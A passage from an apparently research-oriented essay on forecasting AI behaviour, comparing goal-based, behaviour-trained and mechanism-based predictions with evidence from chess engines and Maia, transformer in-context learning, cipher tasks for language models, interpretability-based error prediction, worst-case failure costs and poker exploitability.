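| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

A typical position has at least 20 legal moves, so random guesses would be right roughly 5% of the time. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version was more accurate for stronger players. At depth 15, its accuracy rose from about 36% for players in the 1100s to 41% for those in the 1900s. This supports the idea that a goal predicts capable players better, but the improvement is small given that a player rated 1900 has an expected score of about 0.99 against one rated 1100.

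Stronger engines did not always predict moves better. Stockfish had almost the same accuracy at depths 11, 13 and 15, although its strength differs considerably between them, and it did better at depth 1 than at depth 5. Weakening Stockfish also didn't make it play like a weaker person, since even at depth 1 it predicted the strongest group of players best.

Every Maia network predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela on all nine test sets, and each did best on players near the level it had trained on. Including the previous six moves by each side in the input raised Maia's accuracy by about three percentage points, although the best move in a chess position hardly ever depends on how the players got there. Maia does not use search. When the researchers added a small search, which normally makes a program play better, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points.

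### Whether the engines catch up on stronger players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested players rated up to 2500. Above 1900, Maia's accuracy declined and its lead over the best engines shrank, though Maia 1900 was still five points ahead. The lead shrank partly because Maia's training data included no games at these levels.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. This network was trained on 169 million games, including many by players rated above 2000. The table gives each forecaster's accuracy on games from December 2019. For Leela, it uses whichever of three versions did best.

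| Players' rating | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela | Maia 1100 | Maia-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1600 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 1999 | 39.8% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 54.2% |
| 2000 and above | 44.6% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% |

Maia-2's lead over Leela shrank from 11 points in the weakest group to 5 in the strongest, so the gap narrows even when the behaviour-trained model's data include strong players. Leela overtook Maia 1100 in the top group, so a forecaster whose only behavioural data come from much weaker players would do better to predict the engine's best move.

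Later models predict human moves more accurately. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie, which treats the moves of a game the way a language model treats the words of a text. On 884,049 positions from fast games, Allie predicted 55.7% of moves. The Maia network closest to each player's rating predicted 51.6%, and GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted 53.7%.

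They also gave Allie a small search. This is a form of hybrid prediction, since it combines a model of human habits with a calculation of what helps the player win. Calculating good moves had made Maia worse at predicting amateurs. Allie's search barely changed its overall accuracy, at 55.9%, but improved its predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) reports that Maia-3, which doesn't search, scored 57.1% on the same positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The improvement was larger for stronger players, and for very strong ones Maia-3 was up to five points ahead of the best earlier model without search. Maia-3 also scored higher than Allie with search, so a better network trained on behaviour can learn at least some of what Allie needed search to find.

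Monroe and colleagues think accuracy in predicting the moves of weak and average players has levelled off at around 50% because these players are inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out. Maia-3's accuracy seemed to fall for players rated above 2600. The researchers don't know whether these players are less predictable or the model isn't good enough yet.

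Giving a smaller version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions raised its accuracy in predicting moves from 54.0% to 55.4%. Most of the gain came from weaker players' moves, and it shrank steadily as ratings rose. This supports the idea that stronger players' moves depend more on the position and less on personal habits.

Monroe and colleagues didn't test engines as predictors of human moves, so there is no direct comparison between Maia-3 and Leela for the world's best players. But Leela was about five points behind Maia-2 at predicting the moves of players rated above 2000, and Maia-3 improved on Maia-2 by another five. Leela therefore probably doesn't overtake Maia-3 for players rated below 2600, though it might for players above that level.

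### Online games and tournament games

Engines predict players' moves better in games played in person, where players are generally stronger and have more time than in fast online games. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) compared several forecasters on both kinds of game, leaving out each side's first five moves. They used Leela's network without search.

| Forecaster | Online games | Games played in person |
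| --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, without search | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| Maia | 48.5% | 45.2% |
| Maia-2 | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Allie | 54.9% | 54.5% |
| UniMaia | 54.6% | 56.4% |

For games played in person, Leela correctly predicted more moves than Maia and Maia-2 but fewer than Allie. So whether a crossover appears depends on the players' skill and on which behaviour-trained model the forecaster has. Maia's highest training level was 1900, and Maia-2 groups all players rated above 2000 together, so neither is well suited to strong tournament players.

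UniMaia is another hybrid. Siu and Istead started with one of Leela's networks, kept its weights fixed, and trained additional parts on human games to adjust its choices. These parts also take a written description of the game as input, which could include the players' ratings and the opening. UniMaia's training used about 67 million positions, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. Starting from a network that could already identify good moves may have reduced the amount of human data it needed, though the written descriptions also gave it information the other models lacked.

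The ranking can also depend on the scoring method. In the games played in person, Leela's first choice matched the actual move more often than Maia-2's did, but Leela gave the actual move a slightly lower probability on average, 37.1% compared with 38.4%. A retuned version of the same Leela network gave it 39.4%, so neither Leela nor Maia-2 has a clear advantage on this measure.

Most of these studies use accuracy because an engine normally returns a single move without probabilities. Maia-2 does give probabilities, and Tang and colleagues report that its average perplexity is 4.07, or a log loss of about 1.4 nats. That is about as much uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely moves.

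### When only one move is good

A goal should predict a move best where the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best moves, is large. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured this gap by evaluating both moves with Stockfish at depth 15 and converting the evaluations into chances of winning. As the gap grew, Leela and Maia both predicted human moves more accurately, but Maia's lead over Leela stayed roughly the same.

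Many of these positions are easy for both people and engines. For example, if an opponent has just captured a piece, the only good move may be to recapture. A large action gap makes the goal more informative, but it also makes human behaviour easier to learn, so it doesn't produce a crossover by itself.

Both kinds of system were worse at predicting poor moves. An engine that recommends the best move can predict a mistake only when it misjudges the position. Maia still predicted almost every type of move better than Leela did, including serious blunders.

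McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as making a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the moves in the test were blunders, so always expecting the best move would have been right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone, and 71.7% when it was also given the players' ratings, the time left on the clock and an engine's evaluation of the position.

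Some human behaviour, such as resigning, makes little sense if the only goal is the best possible result. Resigning can never improve a player's result, and an opponent in a winning position might still blunder or run out of time. Allie, which learned to predict resignations from past games, resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of those where the player continued.

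### How often strong engines choose the same move

Even the strongest humans are far from optimal, so a better test of the crossover argument is whether one very strong program can predict another's moves. Stockfish and Leela are both designed to win, and neither has a human player's lapses of attention. Yet when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the two engines on the human test positions, Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest Leela chose the same move only 47% of the time.

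| Forecaster | Same move as Stockfish at depth 15 |
| --- | --- |
| Leela 2700 | 40% |
| Leela 3200 | 47% |
| Maia 1900 | 46% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 45% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 63% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 69% |

Leela was hardly better at predicting Stockfish's moves than at predicting those of players rated 1900, which it matched 46% of the time. Maia 1900, which was trained only on those players' moves, predicted Stockfish almost as well as Leela did. Leela agreed with Maia 1900 in 63% of positions, more often than it agreed with Stockfish.

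The search settings make the 47% hard to interpret. A depth of 15 is shallow compared with Stockfish's tournament searches, and in 2020 Stockfish still evaluated positions with hand-written rules instead of a neural network. The paper doesn't state how much search Leela used. If Leela used little or none, it would have made more mistakes, which would explain some of the disagreement. Today's engines might agree more often if both searched for longer.

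Ties between good moves could also explain much of the disagreement. Suppose both engines always find the best moves and choose at random when several are equally good. If every position had two equally good moves, the engines would agree 50% of the time, which is more than 47%. To get 47% from ties alone, about 80% of positions would need three equally good moves, with a single best move in the rest. If the ties were five-way, about two-thirds of positions would need them.

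Ties that common are possible because the test positions came from amateur games, where one side is often so far ahead that many moves win. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg don't report how much the moves differed in quality when the engines disagreed, or whether the engines agreed more when only one move was good, so we can't separate ties from mistakes in their data.

Networks trained to copy Leela have a similar problem. Monroe and colleagues trained several small networks on games Leela had played against itself, and the networks matched Leela's choice in 57% to 59% of test positions. The researchers note that even an ideal copy would score well below 100%, partly because many positions have several best moves and partly because Leela's self-play includes some randomness. The result isn't directly comparable with the 47%, because the positions and the versions of Leela differed. Still,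 it shows that models trained on behaviour can predict a superhuman player at least moderately well.

Comparing Stockfish with shallower versions of itself is also a small test of predicting a system from its mechanism. A forecaster who runs Stockfish at depth 9 to predict its move at depth 15 is using the system's own program with less computation. The depth-9 predictions were right 63% of the time, well ahead of the strongest Leela, because the shallower version evaluates positions by the same rules and so tends to choose the same move when several are about equally good. At depth 5, the forecaster would have done no better than someone who used Leela's best move as the prediction.

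## Predicting neural networks from their training objective and from their internals

A neural network's goal is usually less obvious than a chess player's, but a forecaster can start from the training objective, the score that training adjusts the network to improve. The forecaster then predicts that the network will do whatever scores highest. This method works best for small transformers trained on artificial data, because researchers can calculate the optimal behaviour exactly.

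### Memorising the training tasks or generalising from them

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training without looking at their weights. They studied in-context learning, where a model uses information in its input to improve its predictions while its weights stay fixed.

They used three kinds of problem. In "balls and urns", the model receives a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one, without being given the proportions of each type. In linear regression, it receives inputs and noisy outputs of an unknown linear function and predicts the output for a new input. In classification, it receives a series of labelled items, then a noisy copy of one of them, and predicts the copy's label.

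Each transformer trained on a fixed number of tasks, such as 100 particular urns. The researchers compared its outputs with those of two predictors, each Bayes-optimal for a different prior. The *memorising predictor* assumes that every sequence comes from one of the training tasks. The *generalising predictor* assumes that a sequence could come from any task in the wider distribution that the researchers drew the training tasks from.

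With two types of ball, an urn works like a biased coin. Suppose training uses only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, though the researchers could have drawn any bias. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% coin, so it gives the next flip a 0.80 probability of heads. The generalising predictor gives heads a probability of 0.60.

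Transformers trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising predictor. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then shifted towards memorising as training continued. A forecaster who considered only the training objective would have wrongly expected every transformer to memorise, because the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had already found part of this pattern in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Below a critical number of training tasks, their transformers matched a predictor designed for only those tasks. Above that number, the transformers matched ridge regression, which is a standard way to fit a linear function to noisy data and also works for new tasks. The researchers called this second behavior "non-Bayesian" because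 it isn't optimal for the training tasks.

To explain why a transformer would generalise when memorising has a lower loss, Wurgaft and colleagues added two assumptions to the objective. Networks favour simple solutions, and they learn less from each example as training goes on. The odds that a transformer memorises then depend on a trade-off between loss and complexity:

log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

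Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor is usually more complex because it has to store every training task.

The forecast of the transformer's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs M and G:

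forecast = w · M + (1 − w) · G, where w = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

If w is 0.3 in the coin example, the transformer should give heads a probability of 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.66.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalises. The loss term grows with N and eventually outweighs the complexity term, and the transformer switches to memorising. More training tasks delay the switch, because the memorising predictor has more to store and storing it reduces the loss by less. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of the complexity penalty to ΔL makes the switch take four times as many steps.

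Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three constants α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs for each combination of network width, input length and problem size. An earlier method, which fits a separate weight for each combination of task count and training stage, would often need more than 900. With three constants, the forecasts had an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression (1 is a perfect fit), an average agreement of 0.92 in classification, and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns. The forecasts were also accurate for task counts and training stages that the researchers hadn't used for fitting.

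The formula also implies that behaviour changes fastest near the boundary where the two predictors are equally likely. Raising the log odds from −0.5 to 0.5 increases w from 0.38 to 0.62, but raising them from 4.5 to 5.5 increases it only from 0.989 to 0.996. A few more training tasks can therefore change a transformer's behaviour considerably near the boundary, but make almost no difference elsewhere. The transformers' behaviour did change most sharply there. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a crossover, meaning one between two strategies that a transformer can learn, not between two methods of forecasting.

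This is a strong result for objective-based prediction, but the objective supplied only the two candidate behaviours. The method also used a preference for simplicity, which is a rough fact about how networks learn, and three constants that came from the transformers' own outputs, so it is partly behaviour-trained.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, where the two predictors often differ least. After many tosses of the 80% coin, both predictors give heads a probability of about 0.8. On a new coin that lands heads 60% of the time, their predictions still differ no matter how many tosses they are given. A forecaster would need the formula most for new tasks like this one.

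Feder and Urbanke tested their transformers on unfamiliar sequences. Besides shuffling the symbols, they took a transformer trained on sources with two independent parts, each following a fixed rule, and changed the rules after 256 symbols. They calculated that changing both rules should cause twice as much extra loss as changing one, or 0.345 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits.

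Any predictor that treated the two parts separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The transformer's loss is better evidence, because it stayed close to the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss before the change, during the jump that followed, and while both predictors slowly adapted.

### Language models and improbable answers

Nobody can calculate the best possible forecast of natural text, so this method can't give exact predictions for a large language model. The training objective can still suggest which questions will be hard for a model.

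McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the fact that language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. They argued that this should make models worse at giving improbable answers, even when a question has only one right answer. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer given question) ∝ P(question given answer) · P(answer)

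One of the tasks is a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one decoding is correct, so it shouldn't matter whether the decoded sentence is common. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly assigns some probability to other decodings.

Suppose the model has learned the cipher imperfectly. Based on what it has learned, the coded message fits the correct sentence 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The model then gives the wrong sentence five times the probability of the correct one. If it had learned the cipher well enough for the correct sentence to fit 1,000 times better, it would give the correct sentence ten times the probability of the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models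 carry it out.

The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tested five models on 11 tasks and found the predicted effects. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
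| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a message in a cipher | Probability of the message | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent sentences. It decoded one message, written with a shift of 12 places, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers and which is more than 100 times as common in internet text.

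A forecaster who assumed GPT-4's goal was to decode the message would have had no reason to expect these differences, because the same steps work for any sentence and any shift. The training objective, which isn't what the user asked for, did predict which questions would be harder. It didn't predict how much harder they would be or what GPT-4 would answer, so it has no log loss to compare with that of other forecasts.

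### Whether the effect persists in newer models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained partly by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and works through a problem before answering. It was still much less accurate at decoding ciphers when the answer was improbable, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Even its lowest accuracy was close to GPT-4's 51% for probable sentences.

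The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For instance, o1 was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, though it produced far more reasoning text for the second letters. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

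McCoy and colleagues cite a 2024 study as evidence that models remain sensitive to probability even when they write out their reasoning in steps. The study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy), tested this with words from five bands of probability and every shift from 1 to 25.

McCoy and colleagues think the results for o1 support their approach. Training on reasoning should improve performance on reasoning tasks, and training on next-word prediction should leave some sensitivity to probability. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any result between no improvement and nearly complete improvement. To predict the size of the effect, a forecaster would have to know how much each stage of training contributes.

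Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 or o1, so these accuracy figures are out of date. Three studies from the first half of 2026 suggest that a related weakness has lasted longer. Models sometimes give the usual answer to a familiar-looking problem even when a changed detail makes that answer wrong.

One example uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors and the host then opens another door with no prize behind it. In the classic version, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a version where switching is the wrong choice, and several models still recommended switching. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. For example, walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, but someone who wants to wash their car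 at a nearby car wash has to take the car there.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that wording a question like a riddle can lead models to use the wrong strategy, but it didn't establish which features of the wording cause this. These studies fit the idea that models favour what is common in their training text, but they are less direct evidence for it than the cipher tests, which varied the probability of the answer while keeping the task the same.

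### A network trained to copy Stockfish

Chess gives a clearer measure of how well a training objective predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to choose the same move as Stockfish. They removed all training positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

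A forecaster who relied on the training objective would always predict Stockfish's move. The table shows how often that prediction would have been right and how often the network chose a legal move.

| Positions | Same move as Stockfish | Legal move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary puzzles | 70.5% | 100% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 67.7% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary positions | 56.3% | 100% |
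| Positions with extra pieces | 30.5% | 97.2% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 2.0% | 90.2% |

On the puzzles, which usually have only one good move, the forecast was almost as accurate for unfamiliar positions as for familiar ones. It was much less accurate in other positions with extra pieces. Part of the drop probably comes from equally good moves, since a player with three queens often has many ways to win. The test also used a newer version of Stockfish than the training data did, so even a network that copied the older version perfectly would sometimes have chosen a different move from the newer one.

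The network's knowledge of the rules carried over to strange boards much better than its choice of moves did. Even on the strangest boards, a prediction that it would make a legal move would have been right nine times out of ten.

### Predicting mistakes from internals

A forecaster with a copy of a network can run it to see what it will answer, but this doesn't reveal whether the answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer is right from its activations. They used five tasks and changed them in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve them. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two given prices, and one of the changes replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

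Their method requires knowing how the model solves the task on familiar questions. To answer the question about prices, for example, a model can check whether the item costs more than the lower limit and whether it costs less than the upper one. The researchers look for the part of the activations that holds one of these intermediate results. If they have found the right part, copying its values from one question into another makes the model answer the second question using the intermediate result from the first.

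In *counterfactual simulation*, they copy this part from a new question into several questions that the model has answered correctly. If the model then gives the same answer as it gave to the new question, it probably reached that answer by its usual method, so they predict that the answer is correct. A second technique, *value probing*, checks how clearly the activations indicate one value of the intermediate result rather than another.

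Huang and colleagues scored each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On familiar questions, their methods did about as well as the probabilities the model gave its own answers, or slightly better. On changed questions, they did significantly better. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included the model's output probabilities and classifiers that read activations without checking whether those activations affect the answer.

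This is good evidence that internals contain useful information about unfamiliar cases that is missing from the outputs. It also suggests that forecasters can combine the two kinds of prediction, using the goal to predict that the model will answer correctly and the internals to judge when that prediction is likely to fail.

But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be. Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer to the new question, so it can't predict anything before the model responds. And somebody has to work out how the model solves each task before the method can be used.

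Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used internals to predict which of several image classifiers would cope best with a new style of picture. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as recognising dogs. For each type of object, they compared a network's circuits across styles. The score is

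score = average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects

If the averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.5. A network scores well if it recognises dogs in much the same way in every style and recognises dogs and horses in different ways.

On a collection of pictures in four styles, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the accuracy of 48 networks on a style they hadn't trained on. Three standard methods that compare activations had correlations of 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. The score doesn't need pictures in the new style, but it also did better than methods that used them.

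Banerjee and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking two networks wrongly falls as they sample more styles. If the difference between two networks' scores varies across M styles with a standard deviation equal to its average, the chance of a wrong ranking is at most 1/M, or one third with three styles. The proof covers only the ranking by score. They assume that a higher score means better accuracy, and support this with experiments.

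Reading internals can also take little compute. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an image classifier's activations for signs of failure. The monitor has 1.3 million parameters, about 5% as many as the classifier, and processes each image in a single pass.

### When explanations of internals fail

One of the best-known circuits helps a language model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work showing that this circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs. Someone who used the circuit to predict the model would be wrong on those inputs, even if they correctly understood how the model handles the usual ones.

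The paper also finds that discovery methods can recover circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation. This is a problem for any forecast that compares circuits by their structure, as Banerjee and colleagues do. Two circuits may look different because the network handles two styles differently, or because the discovery method picked out different parts of the same mechanism. The correlation of 0.88 suggests that structure is informative on average across many networks, but a difference between two particular circuits is weaker evidence.

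It can also be hard to predict what a change to a network's internals will do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test from May 2026 in which a language model had to choose which of several similar internal features would steer another model's response to a prompt. These features responded to similar text and promoted similar words, but had different effects. Even with information about how each feature connects to later parts of the network, the language model scored only 0.355. The test covered selected groups of features, so results for the whole network could differ.

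### How to compare the two methods directly

None of these studies scored forecasts from a system's objective and forecasts from its internals on the same cases. Wurgaft and colleagues did not forecast from the weights, and Huang and colleagues compared internals with output probabilities, not with a forecast from an objective. A direct comparison would need a known goal, a way to calculate the best action, and a series of systems that differ in capability and whose weights are accessible.

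Chess would meet all these conditions. Researchers could take eight Leela networks from different stages of training and run them without search on positions with at most seven pieces, for which tablebases give the result of every move. Each forecaster would assign a probability to every legal move before seeing the network's move.

| Forecaster | Information about the network's play | Additional information |
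| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour-trained | 10,000 past moves | None |
| Objective-based | The same 10,000 moves | The tablebase result of every legal move |
| Mechanism-based | The same 10,000 moves | The weights, and activations from the first third of the layers |
| Hybrid | The same 10,000 moves | Everything the other forecasters have |

All four forecasters would need some past moves to turn their information into probabilities. They would all get the same moves, so any advantage over the behaviour-trained forecaster would have to come from the goal or the internals.

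The limit on layers matters because a forecaster who could use all of them would be running an exact copy of the network. Repeating the experiment with half and then two-thirds of the layers would show how the result depends on the number the forecaster can use.

The main score would be log loss. The researchers should calculate it separately for the exact move and for whether the move keeps the best possible result, since a tablebase can't distinguish between winning moves. They should also separate ordinary positions from unusual ones, such as those with three queens, which a tablebase still covers if there are few enough pieces.

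The number of positions needed depends on how much the difference between the forecasters' scores varies from one position to the next. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1 nat, an average difference of 0.05 nats is twice its standard error with 1,600 positions per network, and an average difference of 0.02 nats is twice its standard error with 10,000.

A crossover point would exist if the mechanism-based forecaster were clearly better for the weaker networks and the objective-based forecaster were clearly better for the stronger ones. If the same forecaster were better for all eight networks, any crossover would lie outside the range tested. The hybrid's score would show how much a forecaster loses by relying on only one method.

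A similar experiment could use language models and shift ciphers. Researchers would take a series of models with public weights and ask each forecaster for the probability that a model will decode a sentence correctly. The objective-based forecaster would know how probable the correct sentence is as ordinary text. The mechanism-based forecaster would use value probing on the model's activations after it has read the message but before it begins to answer. The researchers would first have to find where each model represents the size of the shift.

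In both experiments, forecasters could have similar average scores but differ greatly in how well they predict mistakes. Without search, the strong Leela network that Haque and colleagues tested made errors in 0.23% of four-piece positions. At that rate, 10,000 positions would include about 23 errors, so researchers running these experiments would need to find many more and score the forecasts of them separately.

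## Average performance and worst-case failure

A system can have very low average regret and still cause disasters. Suppose it makes the best choice in every situation except one in a million, where it loses 1,000 units. That loss adds only

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001

to its average regret. Another system that loses 0.01 units in every tenth situation, and never loses more than that, has exactly the same average.

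A test of 10,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 1% chance of including the disaster. If the system then makes a million decisions a day, it will cause one disaster a day on average. Minimax regret, which depends only on the worst case, would distinguish the two systems only if the tester knew which situation to include.

### Weighting prediction errors by cost

A forecaster who always predicts the action that best serves a system's goal is wrong exactly when the system does something else. If the system is close to optimal, these errors are rare, but they include every serious failure.

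Suppose a system fails in one situation in 1,000 and otherwise takes the best action. The goal-based forecaster always predicts the best action. The mechanism-based forecaster correctly predicts 95% of the ordinary actions and 80% of the failures. A wrong forecast causes a loss of 1 unit in an ordinary situation and 1,000 units when the system fails, because nobody is ready to step in. The table compares the forecasters over a million situations.

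| | Goal-based | Mechanism-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions missed | 0 | 49,950 |
| Failures missed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Total cost | 1,000,000 | 249,950 |

The goal-based forecaster is much more accurate, but its errors cost four times as much. In general, the mechanism-based forecaster does better when missing a failure costs more than

m(1 − f) / (f(1 − q))

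times as much as missing an ordinary action. Here f is the system's failure rate, and m and q are the shares of ordinary actions and failures that the mechanism-based forecaster misses. In this example the figure is about 62. If the system failed only once in a million situations, it would be about 62,500, so greater reliability favours the goal-based forecaster again unless the remaining failures are much more serious.

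The mechanism-based forecaster also has to be able to predict failures. If it misses all of them, it does worse than the goal-based forecaster, no matter how severe the failures are.

### Exploitability

In a game, the worst case is an opponent who knows a strategy's weaknesses and takes full advantage of them. The *best response* to a strategy is the opposing strategy that does best against it. *Exploitability* is how much worse than its guaranteed game value a strategy does against the best response:

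exploitability = v − result against the best response

where v is the average result that perfect play guarantees.

In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. The player then loses 0.25 per game on average, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

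The table compares this strategy with two others. The "scissors-lover" plays scissors 40% of the time and the other two 30% each.

| Strategy | Result against a random player | Result against the scissors-lover | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

These strategies all do equally well on average against a random player, but the most exploitable one does best against the player who favors scissors. A tournament can therefore rank more exploitable players above less exploitable ones.

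### Poker programs that rarely lose but are easy to exploit

Researchers have measured exploitability most thoroughly in poker. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, finding the best response to a strategy in the usual way means visiting about 9 × 10^17 game states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, estimated that this would take ten years at three billion states per second. They made the calculation practical, partly by grouping states that look the same to an observer who can't see the private cards. They then measured the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies and found that those with a better worst case didn't always do better in tournaments.

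*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that plays this game almost perfectly. It learned by playing against itself, keeping a running total of its regret for not having chosen each action and favouring the actions with high totals. The table shows how much Cepheus and some earlier programs lose per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

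| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, yet a perfect opponent could have won ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Hyperborean 2009 did better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. The match results have a margin of error of about 2.5 mbb, which is too large to distinguish Hyperborean 2011 from CFR-BR, although Hyperborean 2011 is nearly three times as exploitable.

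Cepheus's remaining weakness is too small to matter in practice. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays the best response to Cepheus at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those 61 million hands, Cepheus would still have about a one-in-20 chance of being ahead.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the game is far too large to calculate a best response exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a simpler test called *local best response*. The tester knows how likely the program is to take each action with each hand, and uses this to work out which cards the program probably holds. The tester then chooses the action that would be best if nobody bet again. These are legal moves, so the best response must win at least as much as the tester does.

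The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them and two older programs, and found that an opponent could win more than 3,180 mbb per hand against each, while folding every hand loses 750. Much of this weakness came from treating similar hands as identical to make the game smaller.

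*DeepStack* (2017) describes a later program that did much better on this test, beating the local best response by more than 350 mbb per hand under a variety of settings. This doesn't put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, because the result can depend on how many bet sizes the local best response can use. Lisý and Bowling found that the local best response lost 536 mbb per hand to another program when it could use only a few bet sizes, but won 2,403 mbb per hand from the same program when it could use 56.

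*Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training a program to find the best response instead of relying on a hand-written rule. This method also gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more, but it works in games other than poker.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

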